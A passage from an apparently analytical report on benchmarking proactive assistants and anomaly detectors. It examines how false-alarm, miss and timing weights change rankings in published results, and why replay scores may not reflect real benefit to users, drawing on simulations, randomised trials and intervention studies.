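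If the ranking does change, the benchmark can publish several named profiles for different kinds of users or situations. The earlier cost examples would give two profiles with m = 1: reminders at home (c = 0.5) and reminders during an appointment (c = 3). During an appointment, Cautious ranks first at both λ = 0 and λ = 1. At home, Slow ranks first at λ = 0 and Eager at λ = 1, but Eager leads Cautious by only 0.13 points. Readers can use the names to find the ranking that applies to them and the scores to see which leads are too small to trust.

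If a benchmark also needs an overall result, Piérard and colleagues recommend averaging the profiles' weights instead of their scores. The two methods give the same result for the combined score, but for ratios such as precision and recall, averaging the scores can produce a ranking that violates basic rules of consistency.

A winner map shows every profile at once. Halin and colleagues draw theirs as a square, with one axis for the importance of hits relative to correct silences and the other for the importance of misses relative to false alarms. Accuracy is at the centre, precision and recall are at two corners, and F1 is halfway along the edge between them. That edge is the most useful part for event streams because its scores leave out correct silences. The square has no axis for delay, so a map for assistants needs one for the timing weight, as in the table above.

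For someone who does not know which weights to use, Halin and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the best worst-case rank across the map. One of their 74 models never ranked lower than 14th. This rule cannot separate the three agents in the example, because each ranks last somewhere on the map. The suggested tie-breaker, average rank, depends on how far the map extends. Extending it to very high false-alarm weights, for example, would favour Cautious.

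Whatever ranking a benchmark chooses, it should also publish the components, as Li and colleagues do in PROEVENT and Yang and colleagues do in their video tests. Tang and colleagues advise against a single leaderboard for all proactive assistants. They would use a common record format but compare agents only within similar settings, such as office software, physical environments or high-stakes services like health care.

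Readers can calculate the ranking by combined score for any λ, c and m from each agent's hits, misses, false alarms and total lateness. To use a curved reward, or to penalise false alarms more during meetings, they also need the time of every intervention and the boundaries of every window.

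## Rank changes measured in published results

The agents in the example day differ so much that each can rank first under some weights. Real systems may differ less. Most benchmarks publish only one ranking, but a few publish scores under several sets of weights, and others publish enough detail to calculate those scores.

### The Numenta scoreboard

The Numenta benchmark scores every detector under three profiles with different penalties for false alarms and misses. The scoreboard in htm-community's *The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark*, a volunteer-run edition of the software, lists 14 detectors besides the perfect and silent ones. It is out of date, since a February 2022 thread on Numenta's forum announced a new leader, ARTime. The table shows the eight detectors that change places with another under at least one profile. The scores for Numenta HTM, the company's own detector, are ranges because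 they vary with the random seed.

| | Few false alarms | Standard | Few misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numenta HTM | 61.7–62.6 | 69.7–70.5 | 74.2–75.2 |
| CAD OSE | 67.0 | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| earthgecko Skyline | 46.2 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| KNN CAD | 43.4 | 58.0 | 64.8 |
| Relative Entropy | 47.6 | 54.6 | 58.8 |
| Random Cut Forest | 38.4 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Windowed Gaussian | 20.9 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| Etsy Skyline | 27.1 | 35.7 | 44.5 |

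Under the profile for few false alarms, four of the 91 pairs change places. CAD OSE overtakes Numenta HTM, Relative Entropy overtakes both earthgecko Skyline and KNN CAD, and Etsy Skyline overtakes Windowed Gaussian. Under the profile for few misses, two pairs change places. KNN CAD overtakes earthgecko Skyline, and Random Cut Forest overtakes Relative Entropy.

Most of the order therefore holds, except for first place, which was already uncertain because CAD OSE's standard score lies within the range for Numenta HTM. The same two detectors also changed places when markNZed corrected a single window.

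None of these changes is strictly a rank reversal, because the detectors' behaviour may change along with the scoring. The benchmark's software picks the best-scoring threshold for each detector under each profile, and that threshold is usually stricter when the profile penalises false alarms more heavily. The published scores do not show whether the same pairs would change places if every detector kept its standard threshold.

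The minimum number of false alarms each detector raises can be calculated from its scores. On the standard profile, one false alarm per labelled anomaly lowers the score by about 5.5 points, and the profile for few false alarms doubles this loss. Windowed Gaussian scores 18.7 points lower on that profile, even after the software has adjusted its threshold. At its standard threshold, it must therefore raise at least 18.7/5.5, or 3.4, false alarms per anomaly. The same calculation gives a minimum of 1.6 for Etsy Skyline and 0.5 for CAD OSE.

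### ProactiveStream under other weights

ProactiveStream has three parts. Sports has 365 opportunities in 1,456 events from people's activity records. Home has 190 opportunities in 1,624 events from 14 days of sensor records in each home. Code has 174 opportunities in 1,459 events from the code repositories.

Three members of the research team independently labelled every event, using everything earlier in the same stream, and then settled their disagreements. They normally gave the label "intervene" only to the first event at which help was possible, but a later event could also get it if the evidence had grown stronger, the help needed had changed or the opportunity had reopened.

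Li and colleagues compared five existing methods with their own agent, ProactMem, which stores recent events, daily summaries and recurring habits. All six used a controller that blocks repeated suggestions. The table gives the results for Code, with hits and false alarms calculated from the published percentages. The last three columns, calculated for this report, show hits minus r times false alarms, where r is the number of hits that one false alarm cancels out.

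| | Hits | False alarms | F1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProactMem | 156 | 233 | 55.4% | 109.4 | 39.5 | −18.8 |
| A-MEM | 135 | 309 | 43.7% | 73.2 | −19.5 | −96.8 |
| Graphiti | 110 | 300 | 37.7% | 50.0 | −40.0 | −115.0 |
| ContextAgent | 105 | 362 | 32.8% | 32.6 | −76.0 | −166.5 |
| Mem0 | 45 | 68 | 31.4% | 31.4 | 11.0 | −6.0 |
| ProactiveAgent | 136 | 639 | 28.7% | 8.2 | −183.5 | −343.3 |
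| Always silent | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mem0 ranks fourth of the five existing methods by F1. If the methods are instead scored by hits minus a fixed penalty for each false alarm, Mem0 ranks first once the penalty exceeds about 0.37 of a hit. It overtakes A-MEM at that point because A-MEM has 90 more hits but 241 more false alarms, and 90/241 is about 0.37. Above a penalty of about 0.66, an agent that never acts outscores all five. A-MEM ranks above Mem0 by F1 because, at A-MEM's F1 score, a false alarm counts only 0.28 as much as a hit.

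If a hit earns 1 point and a miss loses 1, the two limits correspond to false-alarm penalties of about 0.75 and 1.3 points. With the values used earlier for a reminder at home (c = 0.5), A-MEM would rank first of the five. With the values for a reminder during an appointment (c = 3), staying silent would score higher than all five.

On Code, the change affects only the ranks below first place, because ProactMem stays ahead of all five until a false alarm cancels about 0.67 of a hit. Above that, never intervening scores higher. On Sports, first place can change too. ProactMem has the higher F1, 48.8% to Mem0's 44.5%, but Mem0 scores higher if a false alarm cancels less than 0.20 of a hit. Mem0 caught 97.8% of the opportunities and intervened on 81.0% of the other events. An agent that intervened at every event would have an F1 of 40.1%, almost the same as Graphiti's 40.3%.

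On Home, ProactMem ranks first as long as a false alarm subtracts less than 0.95 of the credit for a hit. Of the five existing methods, Mem0 has the best F1 on Sports and the worst on Home. It intervened more often than any other method on Sports and less often than any other on Home and Code. Whether an agent intervenes more or less often than others can therefore depend on the stream as well as on the agent.

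The controller that blocks repeated suggestions also helps only under some weightings of hits against false alarms. On Code, it removed 66 false alarms and 17 hits from ProactMem's proposals, which raised F1 from 53.6% to 55.4%. Someone who would accept four false alarms for one more hit would do better without it, assuming that blocking a suggestion did not affect later decisions.

In one published comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above GPT-5.6 Terra, and Terra above GPT-5.6 Luna, however hits and false alarms are weighted. Li and colleagues replaced Luna with Terra as the language model, then Terra with Sol. The published percentages imply that each replacement brought more hits and fewer false alarms in all three parts.

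Scores also depend on the labels. A second team relabelled 150 events from one stream in each part. Against the new labels, the F1 of the same ProactMem decisions fell from 57.6% to 47.4% on Code and from 68.7% to 55.6% on Home, but hardly changed on Sports. The drop on Code is nearly as large as ProactMem's published lead of 11.7 points over A-MEM. The researchers did not rescore the other methods, whose results might also have fallen, so the ranking may still hold.

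One penalty for all false alarms may be too simple. In the same sample, ProactMem had 24 false alarms each on the Home and Code events. A closer analysis of its proposals found that on Home, 17 interventions repeated help it had already given and six matched no opportunity. On Code, only four were repeats and 16 matched no opportunity. A user might find a second reminder much less annoying than an irrelevant one, or the reverse.

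### Contest winners at different deadlines

Early-detection contests provide a cleaner test of rank reversal because the organisers score the same alerts in several ways. One of their measures, ERDE, penalises a hit after the deadline almost as heavily as a miss.

In the 2023 MentalRiskES contest, programs looked for signs of eating disorders or depression in Telegram users' Spanish posts. *Early Detection of Depression and Eating Disorders in Spanish* (Thompson and Errecalde, 2023) lists the results with deadlines of five and 30 posts. The table shows the winner at each deadline. A lower ERDE is better.

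| | ERDE, 5 posts | ERDE, 30 posts | Median posts before a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders: RobertaLarge baseline | 0.163 | 0.099 | 2 |
| Eating disorders: CIMAT-NLP-GTO | 0.334 | 0.018 | 6 |
| Depression: VICOM-nlp | 0.275 | 0.173 | 2 |
| Depression: SINAI-SELA | 0.395 | 0.140 | 4 |

The longer deadline changed the winner in both tasks. With a deadline of five posts, the penalty is 0.05 for a hit after two posts and 0.73 for a hit after six. With a deadline of 30, both penalties are almost zero, so the ranking depends on accuracy. Both systems that won with the 30-post deadline scored worse than the average entry with the five-post deadline.

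*Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2024* (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2024) reports 44 entries in the anorexia contest, tested on 784 users, 92 of them with anorexia. The same entry, by the team Riewe-Perla, had the best ERDE with deadlines of five and 50 posts. However, an entry by NLP-UNED had the best F1 (0.79 to Riewe-Perla's 0.62) and the best latency-weighted F1 (0.75 to 0.60).

The Riewe-Perla and NLP-UNED entries both found 97% of the users with anorexia, but Riewe-Perla's raised about 109 false alarms and NLP-UNED's about 44, which explains the difference in F1. In ERDE, though, a false alarm has only 0.12 times the weight of a miss, so the 65 extra false alarms add no more to the error than eight misses would.

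NLP-UNED's entry lost on ERDE because some of its alerts came very late. Its median hit came after 14 posts, but its score with the 50-post deadline implies that roughly a quarter of its hits missed the deadline. Latency-weighted F1 uses only the median delay, so the lateness of these hits did not affect it.

Further down the table, the deadline did matter. Three entries by the team UNSL shared second place with a score of 0.03 when the deadline was 50 posts. When it was five, they scored 0.14, worse than the 0.12 of a team that caught nobody. *A Time-Aware Approach to Early Detection of Anorexia* (Thompson and Errecalde, 2024) explains that the team set all three to wait for at least ten posts, already past the shorter deadline, and trained one of them to minimise ERDE with the 50-post deadline.

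The organisers also asked each program to rank all users by risk after every post. One of UNSL's entries produced the best ranking after one post, and one of NLP-UNED's produced the best after 100. The scoring method was the same at both points but the amount of evidence changed, so a benchmark with short streams could favour different systems than a benchmark with long streams would.

### A stable ranking across delay costs

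The rankings were much more stable in the early-classification tests by Renault and colleagues. Unlike the contest entries, most methods in these tests could adapt to each new weighting of delay against errors. The four leading methods were ECONOMY, Calimera, Stopping Rule and the simple confidence threshold.

Two trivial strategies changed rank the most. Answering at the first opportunity matched the leading methods when delay had 70–90% of the weight, and waiting for the whole series did very well when delay carried no penalty. Renault and colleagues report that these strategies beat most published methods at seven of the weightings.

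Methods with similar ranks can also differ in timing. When errors had 80% of the weight, ECONOMY answered earlier than the confidence-threshold method and was somewhat less accurate as a result. Someone who needed early answers might prefer ECONOMY even if the two had the same average cost.

The ranking changed more in the setting where misses were penalized much more heavily and the delay penalty grew exponentially. Stopping Rule matched or beat ECONOMY, the overall winner, when delay had little weight. Calimera fell behind when delay had a lot of weight, partly because it estimates future penalties only for the class it currently predicts.

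The confidence threshold did surprisingly well in this setting for a method that ignores future delay penalties. The penalty became large only after about 60% of the series, and by then the method had usually made its prediction. A new lateness penalty has little effect on the ranking if few agents act late enough to incur it.

### When the scorer forgives lateness

Timing tolerance can also change which detector looks better. *VUS* (Boniol, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 measures using ten anomaly detectors and 900 time series. The paper's own measures add a buffer around each labelled anomaly, so a detection slightly outside the label still earns credit. The VUS measures combine results for many buffer lengths, so nobody has to choose one.

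One comparison tested two detectors on a heart recording: a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, and an autoencoder, which flags data it cannot reconstruct well. The support vector machine had the larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.73 against 0.57), a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. With a buffer, the autoencoder scored higher (0.89 against 0.83). The autoencoder had detected the anomalies more completely, but its signal was misaligned with the labels.

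The same thing happened on a larger scale in data from Yahoo's web services. The average ranks of two detectors, LOF and Matrix Profile, improved from between 4 and 5 on measures without a buffer to between 2.5 and 3 on measures that allowed for lag.

Boniol and colleagues prefer the second ranking because people cannot label the edges of an anomaly exactly. They also found that the VUS measures ranked detectors more consistently across similar recordings. But a consistent measure can still fail to penalize delays that matter. If the autoencoder's signal came late because the detector was slow, a user who needed a prompt warning would be right to prefer the first ranking.

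### Why first place changes when most of the order holds

In July 2026, Lyu stress-tested 12 anomaly-detection measures on 250 recordings, each with one anomaly, using scores from six real detectors. To see how far the measures agreed, Lyu calculated the Kendall correlation between their rankings, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

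The average correlation was 0.684. Six detectors form 15 pairs, so two measures ordered only two or three pairs differently on average. Yet the measures ranked different detectors first on 84% of the recordings when Lyu compared all the replacements for point adjustment, and on 63% when Lyu compared only the recommended measures.

These results are compatible. If two measures differ only in the order of the top two detectors, they agree on 14 of the 15 pairs and have a correlation of 0.87, but they rank different detectors first. Adding more measures also makes it less likely that all of them will rank the same detector first. Close scores at the top may also contribute, because the best detector typically scored 0.98 or more on several measures, which leaves little room for a clear lead.

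Lyu calls the first-place figures only indicative because there were just six detectors. The overall agreement is also uncertain, since the average correlation was below 0.6 on 24% of the recordings.

In the main part of the stress test, Lyu checked whether a detector with no skill could score as well as a real one. The unskilled detectors produced random noise, random drifts, isolated spikes or other signals that did not depend on the data. Lyu counted the recordings on which such a detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score, first with one attempt and then using the best of several attempts. ROC curves plot the share of anomalous points detected against the share of normal points wrongly flagged.

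| | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

A single random attempt rarely did well on any of these measures, but choosing the best of several made a large difference on two of them. A random detector's area under the ROC curve varies widely around 0.5 when a recording has only one short anomaly, so a lucky attempt can score very high. Its area under the precision-recall curve usually stays near the share of anomalous points, typically 0.34%, so luck has much less effect.

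The Numenta scoreboard has a small example of the same problem. htm-community reports that the random detector averaged 11.0 on the standard profile, but its scores ranged from 7.95 to 16.83 depending on the seed. Its best run beat EXPoSE, a real detector that scored 16.4.

No measure was reliable on every dataset. In the Numenta data, the best of 41 random attempts had a range-based F1 close to the best real detector's on 35% of recordings. In a set of server recordings, the best of 41 had an affiliation F1 close to the best real detector's on only 7%, probably because the real detectors were strong. Lyu recommends publishing the number of attempts behind every result. The same advice makes sense for assistants, because a developer who tries ten prompts on the test streams and reports the best one also benefits from luck.

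### How much depends on the test data

A ranking can also change with the data and settings, even when the measure stays the same. Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, compared seven algorithms using 690 datasets. They usually drew 100 datasets at random for each simulated benchmark, and varied the datasets, algorithm settings, random seeds and measure one at a time.

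Five of the seven algorithms each came first in more than 10% of the simulated benchmarks. For each of these five, at most eight random choices were enough to find a benchmark that it won. But of the other two, one won only once in 1,016 benchmarks and the other never won.

The researchers measured instability by taking the standard deviation of each algorithm's rank and averaging it over the algorithms. The result was about 0.34 places, compared with a gap of only 1.51 places between the average ranks of the best and worst algorithms.

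The choice of datasets and algorithm settings caused most of the instability, and random seeds caused very little. The choice of measure also had a fairly small effect, which seems to conflict with Lyu's results. But Klüttermann and colleagues compared only two measures, the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves, and neither rewards early action. They also ranked algorithms over many datasets at once, while Lyu compared rankings on one recording at a time. Their datasets were tables instead of event streams, so the study doesn't show how much a timing weight would change the order.

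They recommend using at least 200 datasets, which reduced the instability to about 0.2 places. ProactiveStream has 17 streams, and no part has more than nine. The recommendation does not apply directly to streams, because each one contains many decisions. But decisions within one home or repository are likely to resemble each other, so thousands of events from a few streams may provide less evidence than the same number of independent events. Mem0 ranked first among the existing methods on Sports but last on Home, which shows how much a ranking can depend on which streams a benchmark includes.

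## What a replay score says about benefit to users

A replay score compares an agent's actions with labels on a recorded day, which the agent could not change. Whether the agent benefits anyone depends on what people do after it acts, and the recording doesn't contain their responses.

### When help changes the rest of the day

On the example day, Eager's alert at 11:00 counted as a false alarm because the annotators had opened the window at noon, when the recorded user had a free hour. Suppose the alert told the user, who was just leaving the clinic, that the prescription was ready at the pharmacy next door. A real user might have collected it at 11:05 and needed no reminder at noon.

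The replay counts the 11:00 alert as a false alarm even though it would have helped. It still requires a reminder at noon, because the recorded user never went to the pharmacy. Eager gives one at 12:05 and scores a hit. Suppose another agent acted like Eager but treated its advice as followed and stayed silent at noon. It would have three hits, one miss and eight false alarms, for an F1 of 0.40 instead of Eager's 0.50. With a real user, the same behaviour would produce four useful interventions and seven false alarms, for an F1 of 0.53.

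Replay scores can also be too high. Eager's afternoon hits still count, although a real user might have muted it by then. The more an agent would change the user's day, for better or worse, the less accurately its replay score measures its effect.

### Benefit compared with no assistant

The quantity a user cares about is a difference:

net benefit = outcome with the agent − outcome without it − burden

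Tang and colleagues define in this way the value of deploying an assistant. Their definition of burden includes privacy, risk and demands on the user's attention, and the comparison can be with an existing assistant instead of no assistant.

A hit is not the same as a benefit. Suppose the user would have remembered the clinic and the prescription anyway, but would have missed the school's call and the moved meeting. Each of the four tasks is worth 1 if it goes well, and each intervention adds a burden of 0.05, whether or not the user needed it. If the user acts on every reminder, the results are:

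| | Tasks that go well | Gain over no agent | Burden | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eager | 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Cautious | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Slow | 4 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.70 |

Cautious has a precision of 1.00 but leaves the user slightly worse off, because it gave two reminders that the user did not need.

A recording made without an assistant shows only the outcome without one. If the recorded user left for the clinic on time, a benchmark could give less credit for a reminder to leave. A live test would show only the outcome with the assistant, because nobody can live through the same morning both with and without a reminder. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* that researchers can therefore only estimate average effects, by comparing many people or many moments.

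### Estimating benefit from logged decisions

Importance weighting uses the records of one assistant to estimate how well another would have done. It works only if the first assistant chose partly at random. The steps are:

1. For each decision, log what the assistant knew, what it did, the probability with which it chose that action, and the outcome for the user after subtracting the burden.
2. Work out the probability that the new agent would have taken the same action in the same situation.
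3. Divide the new probability by the old one to get the decision's weight.
4. Multiply each outcome by its weight and average the results over all the decisions.

Suppose the old assistant faced 100 similar moments and sent a reminder with probability 0.25 at each one. It sent 25 reminders, with an average outcome of 0.8, and stayed silent 75 times, with an average outcome of 0.4. The new agent would send a reminder with probability 0.75.

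reminders: 25 × (0.75 / 0.25) × 0.8 = 60

silences: 75 × (0.25 / 0.75) × 0.4 = 10

The estimate for the new agent is (60 + 10) / 100, or 0.70 per decision. The old assistant averaged 0.50, and an agent that never acted would average 0.40.

The log must contain the correct probability of each action the old assistant could take, and the old assistant must sometimes have taken every action the new agent might take in the same situation. Many assistants fail the second condition. If an assistant always acts when its estimate of need passes a threshold, its log has no examples of it staying silent in those situations.

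Long streams are also harder to evaluate because one intervention can change what happens next, so researchers have to multiply the weights of successive decisions. If the old assistant tossed a coin at each of 20 decisions in a day, only about one day in a million would match every choice that a given non-random agent would make. Tang and colleagues point to methods that reduce this problem by also modelling the outcomes, but these still need suitable logs.

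### Simulated users who respond

A simulated user can react to the assistant, and researchers can repeat the same simulated morning as often as they like. The *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, released in April 2026, uses a language model to play a phone user. This user must go through apps screen by screen, as a person would, while the assistant can read from all of them directly. In each turn, the user acts first, and then the assistant watches, looks up information or proposes a task. If the user accepts, the assistant carries out the task.

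The benchmark has 143 tasks, and the researchers tested seven models four times on each task. The table shows four of those models, and newer models have since overtaken all four.

| | Tasks completed | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

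Gemini and Claude completed almost the same share of tasks, but Claude made fewer proposals and the user accepted more of them. After 74.7% of Gemma's proposals, the user in the simulation neither accepted nor refused but first looked for more information, a reaction that a replay cannot show. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the proposal came too early, as when an assistant suggests scheduling a meeting and the user has seen only the subject line of the email. Most of these cases were unresolved when the simulation stopped after ten turns, so some of the proposals might have been acceptable later.

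The results also depend on which model simulates the user. The researchers repeated 50 of the tasks with three different simulated users. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed.

| Simulated user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 45.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.0 | 25.0 | 26.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 36.5 | 36.5 | 44.5 | 11.5 |

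The paper's statement that the assistants' relative order stayed the same is true of first place by acceptance rate, which Claude held with every user, but not of tasks completed. On tasks completed, Claude led Gemini by 10.5 points with one user, tied it with another, and trailed it by 8 points with the third.

The researchers acknowledge that their simulated users do not get tired or differ in how much they trust the assistant. Fatigue and low trust are among the main reasons a person might mute an assistant. The main results also lack a run without an assistant, so they do not show how many tasks the users would have completed alone. That comparison would be easy to add in a simulation.

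### Short studies with people

Tang and colleagues list 13 benchmarks and studies of proactive assistants. Only one, the hour-long study of the smart-glasses assistant ProMemAssist, had people use different versions of an assistant to compare them. ProMemAssist estimates what the wearer is holding in mind, and delays or drops messages that seem likely to interfere with it.

Twelve engineers and scientists each did four tasks, such as packing for a trip or setting a dinner table, two with ProMemAssist and two with a version in which a language model decided when to speak. ProMemAssist delivered 130 messages and got 32 positive responses, such as a participant packing the medication it had mentioned. The other version delivered 332 messages and got 31 positive responses.

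Participants also reported less frustration with ProMemAssist, at 2.3 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.1. This was the only significant difference among ten survey questions, so it could be due to chance. Ratings of timing and helpfulness did not differ significantly. Nobody did the tasks without an assistant, so the study can't show whether either version is better than having none.

### Randomising prompts at each decision

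A micro-randomised trial directly measures the difference between acting and staying silent. Researchers randomise whether a person gets a prompt at each decision point. These points may come several times a day, so one person can contribute hundreds of decisions. The researchers then compare what happened after prompts with what happened after silences.

Qian and colleagues describe HeartSteps, a six-week trial of an app that encouraged people to walk. The app had five decision points a day, at times chosen by each participant. At each one, it sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 and otherwise sent nothing. The researchers counted the participant's steps over the 30 minutes after each decision point. They had planned to send about two suggestions a day, but pilot tests showed that people missed about one a day because their phones were in a bag or coat, so they raised the number to three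 so that people would see two.

*Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the protocol for a later trial, reports that suggestions in HeartSteps raised the average step count by 24%. The effect was strongest early and did not last the full six weeks. A one-day test would have missed this decline, and a replay could not have measured the effect.

Even this design does not give an assistant one fixed value because, as Qian and colleagues explain, the effect of a prompt depends on the prompts before it. A suggestion that works when people get one every other day may have no effect when they get four a day. A trial with Cautious's schedule would therefore not show how people respond to a prompt from Eager. The short-term outcome can also be misleading, since someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less later in the day.

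Some choices should not be randomised. HeartSteps never sent prompts when its sensors suggested that the participant was driving, so the trial provides no evidence about prompts at those moments. An assistant could reasonably randomise a clinic reminder between 09:02 and 09:10, but it should not block a call from a child's school to measure the effect.

### Accurate predictions, worse outcomes

An agent that accurately predicts when something will go wrong can still do harm by stepping in. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, called a critic, to predict failures by other AI agents as they worked. Given one failing and one successful example, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

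On a set of difficult questions, letting a critic undo actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. With the same critic, GLM-4.7's success rate stayed at 70.3%. The critic's somewhat lower accuracy for MiniMax, 90%, hardly explains the 26-point loss. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. MiniMax often abandoned a correct answer and never recovered.

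Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a simple formula:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the share of tasks that would fail without help, r is the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, p was about 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. The predicted change is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. In a full test on 202 tasks, the best method gained 2.8 points. The pilot had only about five successes per run, so its value for d is a rough estimate.

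Better prediction would have helped only a little. With Qwen-3-8B, the success rate on the questions was 57% without intervention, 51% with the critic and 49% with equally frequent random interventions. Intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised the success rate to about 65%.

The study interrupted AI agents, and people may be better at ignoring bad advice. But the formula applies to people too. Suppose a user would forget the clinic on 10% of days, and a reminder rescues 80% of those days. If the reminder also distracts the user into being late on 10% of the other days, it does slightly more harm than good:

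0.10 × 0.80 − 0.90 × 0.10 = −0.01

A replay would count the reminder as a hit every day.

### Where the weights could come from

The combined score needs penalties for false alarms and misses and a weight for timing, and developers could ask users for these values. *Pro²Assist* (2026), a study of an assistant for augmented-reality glasses, asked its 20 participants how long a delay they would accept and how they preferred to receive help. But only two had used a smart assistant for this kind of task before, so most had little experience to draw on. People may also underestimate how much repeated alerts will annoy them over a day.

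Records of which offers users accept and dismiss are easy to collect and show behaviour rather than opinion. If people tend to switch an assistant off when fewer than a quarter of its alerts are useful, one false alarm cancels about a third of a hit. But these records cover only moments when the assistant acted, so they miss the times it stayed silent when the user needed help. An assistant tuned to raise its acceptance rate would learn to offer help only when the user is almost certain to accept. Tang and colleagues add that a high acceptance rate can come from persuasive default settings or easily pleased users. An ignored alert is also not always unwelcome, since some HeartSteps users had simply left their phones in bags.

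Measuring hits and false alarms in time puts them in the same unit. If a useful reminder saves ten minutes and a needless one takes a minute to recover from, a false alarm subtracts a tenth of what a hit adds. This leaves out effects that take no time, such as embarrassment during a medical appointment. In the ProMemAssist study, average task times were close, at 175 and 182 seconds, but participants reported different levels of frustration.

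For rare but serious events, the harm of a miss is probably the best guide. A missed call about an injured child is clearly worse than a late prescription. But such harm is hard to quantify, and a very high penalty for misses would justify almost constant interruption. The penalty should also reflect only the harm that the assistant could have prevented, so a missed call from the school matters less if the school would have reached the other parent.

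None of these sources can set all the weights alone. A sensible starting point is to base the weights on time lost for ordinary reminders and on the harm of a miss for urgent ones. Randomised trials could then test whether users are better off with the resulting agent.

### The case for replay

HeartSteps needed 44 adults and six weeks to test two kinds of prompt, the walking suggestions and an evening reminder to plan the next day's activity. A replay can test a new agent as soon as it is ready, without bothering anyone. Every agent gets the same events, so a developer can change one part of an agent, run the same day again and find the decision that changed. A replay can also safely test an agent that might do something harmful.

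Replay is fairly realistic for tasks where the user's response to one message rarely changes whether the next is needed, such as announcing that a lift door has opened. It is also good at ruling out bad agents, since an assistant that raises hundreds of false alarms an hour is unlikely to help anyone, however people react. Small differences in score between good agents are harder to interpret, especially over a whole day of reminders.

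The best test of replay scores would be to rank several agents by them, then run a randomised trial to see whether the higher-ranked agents benefit users more. Tang and colleagues list 13 benchmarks and studies, but none measured an assistant's long-term benefit against a suitable comparison, so they cannot show how well replay scores predict that benefit.
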